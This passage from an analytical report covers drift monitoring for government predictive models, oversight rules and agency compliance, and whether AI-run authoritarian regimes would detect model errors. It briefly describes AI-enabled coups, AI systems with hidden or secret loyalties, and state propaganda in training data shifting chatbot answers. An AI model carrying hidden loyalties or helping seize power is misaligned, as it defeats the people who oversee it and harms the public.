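Continuous monitoring also has to account for help that makes a correct prediction look wrong, as early calls to job seekers can. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* why looking only at untreated patients, the simplest solution in hospitals, can go wrong.

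Suppose a model correctly gives 100 surgical patients a 10% risk of nausea and another 100 a 40% risk. The model predicts "no nausea" for anyone below 50%, so without treatment it will be wrong about 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second. Doctors have a drug that prevents nausea, and at first they give it to 20 of the higher-risk patients. The model is wrong about 42 of the 180 untreated patients, or 23%. Later, the doctors trust the model more and treat 80 of the higher-risk patients. The model is now wrong about 18 of the 120 untreated patients, or 15%. It appears to have improved, although neither the model nor the patients have changed.

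Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing patients with the same score. Untreated patients with a score of 40% still have nausea 40% of the time, however many others the doctors treat. The comparison is valid if, among patients with the same score, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. It can also work when doctors use information the model lacks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if doctors always choose the frailest patients for treatment, the untreated patients with a score of 40% may have a true nausea rate of only 30%. If that rate later rose to 45%, the comparison would still show the 15-point increase.

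To decide when a difference is large enough for an alarm, the researchers use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In simplified form, it is

total = sum of (actual outcome − predicted probability), from a chosen starting patient to the latest one

For each patient, the software subtracts the predicted risk from the actual outcome, which is 1 for a patient with nausea and 0 for one without, and then adds up the differences. If the model is calibrated, the positive and negative differences roughly cancel out. For example, if 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 30% and 42 of them have nausea, the total is +12, but with a calibrated model it would usually be between −9 and +9. Nobody knows when a change began, so the software calculates the total from every possible starting patient and keeps the largest, positive or negative. It then simulates many series of patients for whom the model is still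 correct, and sets the alarm limit so that only a chosen share of those series cross it by each date.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea using records from January 2018 to May 2019, left it unchanged, and replayed records from mid-December 2019 onward as if they were arriving live. The alarm sounded in late 2020. The researchers offer three possible causes: a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic's effect on which patients had surgery, and the effect of infection with the virus on many patients' health.

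The result is encouraging but not strong evidence. The researchers allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and assumed that treatment met the condition described above. Even if the pandemic caused the alarm, it came months after the pandemic began.

In their simulations, greater trust in the model generally delayed detection, because doctors then treated most high-risk patients and left few untreated ones to observe. Similarly, an employment service that immediately called every job seeker with a high score would have no uncalled high scorers for comparison. It could leave a few people out at random, but that is hard to justify if the calls help.

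### Recalibrate, retrain or suspend

An alarm shows only that predictions and outcomes no longer match, so someone has to find the cause before choosing a repair. If a database has started returning zeros, the agency should fix the database rather than change the model.

Recalibration replaces each score with the outcome rate that the agency now observes for cases with that score. It is quick and suits a change in how common the outcome is. If the risk factors have changed in importance, as they did for arrests in Chicago, the model needs retraining, which refits all its weights. Retraining requires recent outcomes for every type of case, including those the old model did not flag.

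Suspending the model makes sense when its errors do serious harm and no repair is ready. The agency then needs another way to decide cases and staff who know how to use it.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared several policies for updating a model, using data on 1.35 million loans. They trained the model on loans issued before 2010 and checked it once a year for nine years. They assigned a cost of 1 to recalibration, 5 to retraining and 6 to doing both, so retraining every year cost 45. A selective policy left the model alone when the inputs had changed little, recalibrated it after a moderate change if calibration had worsened, and retrained it after a large change. They report that this policy cut the cost by about 73% and made performance steadier from year to year, with only a modest loss in ranking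 accuracy.

The savings depend on the costs that Rahman and Tabassum assumed. They also chose the thresholds for "moderate" and "large" from the same nine years they tested the policy on, so a lender starting in 2010 could not have matched the result. Steadiness is also an odd goal, because a model that was equally bad every year would get a perfect score.

For a government agency, the rule's more serious flaw is that it does nothing when the inputs look unchanged, even if outcomes show that calibration has collapsed, as happened at the imaginary benefits agency. Evidence from outcomes should be enough to trigger a repair.

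Replacing a model too often causes problems beyond the computing bill. After a false alarm, the agency may replace a working model with a worse one. Staff have to learn how each new version behaves, and the agency has to start a new record of its outcomes. If outcomes take a year to arrive and the agency replaces its model every six months, each version will be replaced before anyone has fully checked it.

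Frequent retraining can still work where outcomes come quickly. Feng and colleagues kept retraining a model that predicts nausea after surgery, which appears soon after the operation. They monitored the model from October 2020, and the monitoring raised no alarm. The model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is not much better than chance. In their simulations, retraining adjusted quickly to small shifts but was slow to catch up after a large one.

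### Rules that require monitoring

In April 2025, OMB issued a memorandum on US federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to detect fraud in public services, decide whether someone can keep a benefit, or predict reoffending.

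For high-impact systems, agencies must carry out tests and periodic human reviews "where feasible". OMB requires monitoring that can detect "changes to the context of use or associated data", which is close to a definition of drift. Agencies must also let people appeal "when appropriate" and collect feedback from users and the public. They had 365 days to document these practices, and must safely stop using any system that does not comply.

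The memorandum does not specify a monitoring method. Its monitoring rule mentions neither random audits nor comparisons with outcomes, so an agency could satisfy the wording with an input alarm that misses a pure relationship shift. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and small pilots and intelligence agencies are exempt. The definition of AI covers even very simple models but excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a hand-written list of audit rules could go unchecked however old it was.

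GAO's accountability framework includes continuous monitoring, but agencies are not required to follow it. Monitoring is also one of the five pillars of GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which covers GAO's own systems. GAO has found that OMB's guidance does not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

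Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that supply AI systems, to collect and analyse performance data on high-risk systems for as long as they are in use. An agency that buys such a system has the lighter duty of monitoring its operation and reporting problems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

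Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to monitor the results of their systems on a schedule and to offer people a way to challenge decisions. American bank supervisors issued more specific guidance on model risk as early as 2011. They asked banks for "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's predictions with what actually happened.

### What federal agencies have reported

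OMB's deadline for AI risk management passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had 90 high-impact systems in use, filled in every field on compliance. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as still in progress. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among the agencies that had published no update.

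Some agencies avoided the requirements by moving systems out of the high-impact category. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had done this with two systems and the Environmental Protection Agency with one. These may have been reasonable corrections, since the two at Energy were general office assistants. But agencies apply the category very differently. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the Department of Health and Human Services put two of its nearly 450 uses in the category, while Veterans Affairs put in 59% of its own.

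Which AI uses count as high-impact remains in dispute. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and that its inspector general has since called for better classification. Hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but the Office of Personnel Management has advised that AI that only supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

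Public records show little about how agencies monitor the systems they classify as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register compiled from agencies' own descriptions, lists 3,611 systems, of which 445 are high-impact. Some agencies answered the question about monitoring with the phrase "Yes – Monitoring Established", which could mean a yearly random audit or a screen that shows whether the server is running. The register lists only 16 systems with an appeal process, but it records blank fields as "not stated", so others may have one too.

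## Whether a state without independent officials would receive the warning

Monitoring a model helps only if someone reads the results and can safely report bad news. The table compares 13 failures by how long they lasted and who found them. It leaves out the Chicago arrest models because no court used them.

| Case | What changed or went wrong | How long it lasted | What revealed it | Finder independent of the operator? |
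|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Flu estimates ran too high | About 18 months before it was widely known | CDC counts, which outsiders compared with Google's | Yes |
| French electricity forecasts | Lockdown cut demand | Visible on the first day | Meter readings | No |
| US unemployment claims, 2020 | Seasonal factors exaggerated a surge | Over 5 months | Raw counts, which outside economists read | Yes |
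| US COVID-19 case forecasts | Predicted ranges were too narrow | About a year from clear warning to withdrawal | Reported cases | No |
| Sepsis alerts in Michigan | Alerts multiplied as COVID-19 arrived | 3–4 weeks | Nurses' complaints | No |
| US credit scores | Lenders had to list some unpaid loans as current | Over a year | Economists who compared defaults with unemployment | Yes |
| US tax audit formulas | Formulas relied on returns for 1988 | 13 years | The IRS's own no-change rate and GAO | Partly |
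| US tax-credit risk scores | No update since 2001 | Over 20 years | GAO | Yes |
| PATTERN prison score | Racial gap grew at the same score | Grew across releases from 2016 to 2019 | Reviews by another agency in the same department | Partly |
| Allegheny child-welfare score | Database queries returned zeros | Over 2 years | Not published | Unknown |
| British benefit advances | Model referred some age groups too often | Unknown | The department's own assessment | No |
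| New York City chatbot | Illegal advice to businesses | Over 2 years | Journalists, within 6 months | Yes |
| Canadian tax chatbot | Too little material on business tax | Unknown | Auditor general | Yes |

Whoever found the problem counts as independent if they did not answer to the organisation that ran the model. They can still be part of the state, as GAO is.

### A five-step argument about rule by AI

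*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. The group might control AI workers loyal only to its leaders, plant hidden loyalties in systems that others use, or keep the most capable AI for itself. A summary of the report points out that even dictators currently depend on soldiers and civil servants, but AI could end that dependence.

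Suppose such a group succeeded and then used AI to collect taxes, pay benefits and decide whom the police should watch. There is an argument that its models would stay wrong for longer than those of a state with independent officials:

1. The changes that are hardest to notice do not show in a model's inputs.
2. Noticing them takes outcome data that the model did not select.
3. In most known cases, someone outside the organisation running the model produced or read those data.
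4. A regime that has seized power has reasons to weaken auditors, statisticians, courts and researchers.
5. Its errors would therefore last longer.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) makes a similar argument about existing autocracies. Machine learning can reinforce its own biases anywhere, but in a democracy the people it harms can protest, and voters, courts or newspapers may force a correction. An autocracy has fewer such channels, so its leaders may never learn of the bias. Farrell later called the essay's theses "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). The five-step argument is also a prediction, since no regime of the kind Davidson and colleagues fear exists yet, but there is evidence on its separate steps.

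### People who adapt to a model or hide from it

Alarms that use only inputs cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the inputs themselves stay the same, so the first step holds in those cases. A repressive state also causes shifts, because people change what they say when they fear a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how users of censored platforms invent homophones, euphemisms and puns to get past the software.

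Suppose 1,000 people each post one criticism of the government a week, and a model flags 900 of the posts. After a wave of arrests, 500 of these people switch to a pun that the model does not detect, and 200 stop posting. The other 300 carry on as before, and the model flags 270 of their posts. The number of flagged posts has fallen by 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. A minister who saw only this number could conclude that the arrests had won people over.

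The pun causes a relationship shift because people now use a harmless phrase to criticize. An input alarm might still catch it if the phrase suddenly became common. The people who went silent are harder to study because they leave no posts to check and no examples for training the next model. The Carnegie Endowment notes that repression itself produces this shortage of data.

Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls the shortage an "authoritarian data problem" and argues that AI gets worse as repression increases. According to Farrell, Yang tested this on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a Chinese company's model for judging how politically sensitive a post was. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that more censorship and repression lowered the AI's accuracy. The drop was larger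 during crises, when people say what they really think. Crises therefore cause sudden drift when the ruler most needs the model.

More data of the same kind barely helped, because a larger collection of posts by cautious people still lacks what they avoid saying. Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China does not censor, improved accuracy considerably. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue more generally in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to repressive AI. A regime could repair some of the damage this way for as long as free countries exist. The repair would be limited, because Chinese speakers abroad talk about different things than people in China would if they were free to. Foreign posts would also not help a tax or benefits model, because they contain no information about undeclared income at home.

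These results come from one country and one task. Farrell does not know how Yang obtained the company's model, and the company is unnamed, which makes the test hard for others to repeat.

Language models can also absorb propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Nature* that state-coordinated media in the training data can change a model's answers, even when the government has no control over the model. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* quotes Yang as saying that small additions to the training data were enough to produce systematically different answers. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang notes that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked about him in Chinese than in English. A ruler who asked such a model about the public mood might get his own government's slogans. The research did not test this use, but this risk follows from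 the same mechanism.

### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers had this problem long before computers. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people really admire him. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Nero concluded that only the Greeks understood music, because Greek cities sent him every prize they had and applauded him wildly.

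Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn the idea into a mathematical model. In the model, people always praise a popular ruler in public, and they sometimes praise an unpopular one out of fear. By Bayes' theorem,

probability that the ruler is popular, given public praise = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × q]

Here p is the probability, before anyone speaks, that the ruler is popular, and q is the probability that people praise him even if he is unpopular. More repressive regimes have a higher q. Suppose p is 40%. In a mild regime where q is 10%, hearing praise raises the probability that he is popular to 87%. In a harsh regime where q is 90%, the probability rises only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from the praise.

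He then has to decide whether to trust the praise, which may be false, or mobilise security forces he may not need. Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu trusted the praise in late 1989, when he addressed a crowd that officials had gathered for him in Bucharest. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

However, ignorance does not always make a ruler less secure. Repression also makes it easier to mobilise, and in the model the most repressive rulers always do so, whether or not a threat exists. The least repressive face no dilemma, because praise in their countries is usually sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues also find that partly competitive elections can ease the dilemma by revealing some of the discontent. This is awkward for the five-step argument because it implies that a harsh regime can survive for years without knowing what people think, and so may feel little pressure to find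 out.

The dilemma concerns opinions, which people can hide. Fear does not change the reading on a household's electricity meter. The argument that errors will last is therefore much stronger for models of loyalty or public anger than for forecasts of electricity demand.

### Who noticed the failures

Outsiders found most of the errors only if partly independent discoveries are counted. Independent people or bodies found six of the 13 failures in the table, and two more discoveries were partly independent, making eight. But the chatbot errors and the Allegheny zeros were not drift, and the fault in the British model may not have been. Without those four cases, outsiders found four of the remaining nine, the operators' own staff found three, and the other two discoveries were partly independent.

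The sample also over-represents failures found by outsiders, because auditors and academics publish what they find, while an agency that repairs its own model seldom does. The number of failures that belong in the "No" column is therefore unknown.

Insiders seem to have noticed errors fastest when the errors caused them trouble, as at EDF and the hospital in Michigan. The credit bureaus and the IRS had no such trouble, and outsiders drew attention to their errors. These are only a handful of cases, and the pattern may have other explanations, such as how quickly the outcomes arrived.

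The argument's second step is too strict, because neither the nurses nor the economists who doubted the credit scores needed complete outcome data. Someone still needs information from outside the model, and complete outcome data are the most reliable kind.

Replacing officials with AI would remove independent critics and also staff who know the cases first-hand. Nurses in Michigan and fraud investigators in Britain worked for the organisations that used the models, but they saw patients and claims that the models received only as data. A democracy could lose that knowledge without a coup, by automating the jobs. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns of such a loss, in which AI makes institutions process and respond to what the public tells them less faithfully.

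### Why rulers weaken the people who count

Autocrats have a practical reason to dislike good statistics. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) cites research by Hollyer and colleagues, who found that publishing credible economic data can make mass protest easier in autocracies. One explanation is that people who are privately unhappy learn from the figures that others have reason to be unhappy too. Some governments stop publishing data altogether, as Tanzania did with its pandemic data in May 2020, according to American Scientist's *Pandemic Data Collection in Authoritarian Regimes*.

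Lower officials also distort the figures. *Juking the stats*, a study of Chinese economic data, explains that central governments use statistics to monitor local officials because full audits are expensive. An official whose career depends on a number has a motive to falsify it. Farrell and colleagues cite Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. China had built an online system for reporting diseases, but local authorities did not use it. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept announcing "no new cases" until important political meetings were over.

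But a ruler can stop publishing statistics and still collect them. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials see and set up petition systems, because they want to know what people think without the public learning it too. So checks would probably become secret rather than disappear. But secrecy leaves fewer people able to spot an error. Outside economists caught the error in American unemployment claims because the Department of Labor published the raw counts. If only a few analysts had seen those counts, one of them would have had to notice the problem and tell a superior.

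### The dismissal of the American labour statistics commissioner

Elected leaders also put pressure on statisticians. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the United States had gained only 73,000 jobs in July. It lowered its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer.

The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) reproduces articles that report Trump's reasons for the firing. Trump said the report was "RIGGED" to make him and other Republicans look bad. He also accused McEntarfer of faking job figures before the 2024 election to help his opponent, and cited earlier corrections of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs as evidence. His adviser Kevin Hassett gave a milder justification, according to Bloomberg's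 *Trump’s Former Jobs Data Chief Decries Firing of His Successor* (2025), saying that the bureau had explained its revisions poorly and needed a "fresh set of eyes". When an interviewer asked whether Trump would dismiss anyone whose data he disagreed with, Hassett said no.

Statisticians rejected these reasons. The American Statistical Association explained that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and does not see them until shortly before publication. The bureau also routinely corrects its first figures as more employers answer its survey, so large revisions are not evidence of fraud, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head,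 Prompting Concerns About Data*. In a separate statement, the American Statistical Association (2025) compared the dismissal to "blaming your doctor for your diagnosis".

When an agency revises an estimate, it publicly admits that the earlier one was wrong. An official who can lose their job over a large revision has a reason to avoid making one. If they avoid it, users of the data would keep trusting the first estimate.

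The bureau does not seem to have reacted in this way. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence of manipulation and says the bureau has since published job losses for several months. On 7 August 2026, it again made large downward revisions, the biggest since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Later that day, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist from the bureau, as her successor.

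Public attention may have protected the bureau. The American Statistical Association counted 86 news outlets that covered the dismissal within four days, and at least 23 organisations issued statements. The association thinks the coverage probably helped to block Trump's first nominee, whom critics considered unqualified and partisan. It found only about eight articles on the 2005 case of the director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, who lost his post after refusing to alter a summary of survey results on traffic stops. The association calls its analysis preliminary. If attention does protect statisticians, a regime that controls the press can remove them and face few consequences.

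Lack of money and staff may be a greater threat than falsified figures. Mutikani reports that more than a third of the bureau's senior positions were estimated to be vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations. The bureau had also cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes. Some of these problems predate Trump, since governments of both parties had underfunded the bureau for years. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, the economist Heidi Shierholz argues that employees would expose any actual meddling, but that lost trust and resources could do more harm in the long run. If a regime had replaced those employees with AI, nobody would be there to expose the meddling.

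### Whether a ruler could order the truth

A ruler needs accurate information to raise money and stay in power, and can order random audits to get it. This is in one respect easier for a dictator, who can ignore public objections to the audits. Such objections were one reason the IRS relied on data from 1988 for so long. A dictatorship could audit 100,000 random taxpayers every year, and its tax model might be more up to date than the American one.

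The auditors would still have to recognise errors and report them honestly. AI could help with honest reporting. Truex's podcast *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* discusses how a government could get its information from machines and depend less on people with interests of their own. Software that read hospital records directly might have alerted Beijing to the outbreak in Wuhan while local officials were still denying it.

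An AI auditor has more difficulty recognising a model's errors if it resembles that model. Suppose a benefits agency audits 590 random claims, of which 12 are wrong in a familiar way and 18 in a new way. Human investigators who visit the claimants find all 30 errors. An AI auditor trained on the same old cases as the scoring model finds the 12 familiar errors and only 2 of the new ones. It reports 14 errors, which looks like a normal year. The ruler could avoid this by giving the auditor different data or sending people to check, but he would first have to suspect that the two systems miss the same errors.

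A ruler might also doubt the auditor's loyalty. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If the ruler had replaced his officials, he would have to use one AI system to check another, and he could have good reason to doubt their reports.

### Whether faster retraining would help

AI can also monitor a model around the clock and retrain it overnight, while an office might take months. This could give a dictatorship an advantage over a slow democracy in modeling electricity demand or tax returns. But retraining requires data on outcomes, which a dictatorship gets no sooner than a democracy does.

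If the police detain everyone whom a model scores as a likely rebel, nobody will find out which of them would have rebelled. Correct predictions and false alarms will look the same in the files, and retraining on those files would treat every detention as correct.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a related problem that better software does not remove. Any such model needs a threshold for flagging people. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are plotting against the government. With a low threshold, the model might flag 90 plotters and 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. With a high one, it might flag 50 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. Flagging more innocent people causes anger, but raising the threshold leaves more plotters undetected. According to the article, rulers swing between the two, with China as an example. A more accurate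 model would reduce both kinds of error, but a ruler would need trustworthy data on outcomes to know that he had one.

### Twenty years without an update in democracies

Independent institutions such as Congress, the courts, universities and a free press did not keep the American models current. The IRS left its tax-credit risk scores unchanged for more than 20 years, and New York used the same pretrial score from 2003 to 2020. Even a problem that is discovered promptly may not be fixed. New York City kept its chatbot online for well over a year after journalists exposed its illegal advice.

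These cases show that independent checks can be slow, but not how long the same errors would have lasted without those checks. Finding out would require a similar list of cases from authoritarian states, and none appears to exist. Secrecy may be the reason, but the lack of a list is not evidence that those states' models are worse. It is plausible that errors in some models would last longer without independent checks, but this has not been tested for any model.

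The possibility that such a state would miss the warning is most plausible where an error does not harm the ruler. He would hear about a failing electricity forecast as soon as EDF did, and he would want to repair a tax model that lost him money. But wrongly refusing a benefit saves the state money, and a person whom a model wrongly lists as disloyal cannot safely complain. GAO's request that the IRS report unanswered audits separately could help reveal wrongly refused credits, but a ruler interested only in revenue would have no reason to make such a request.
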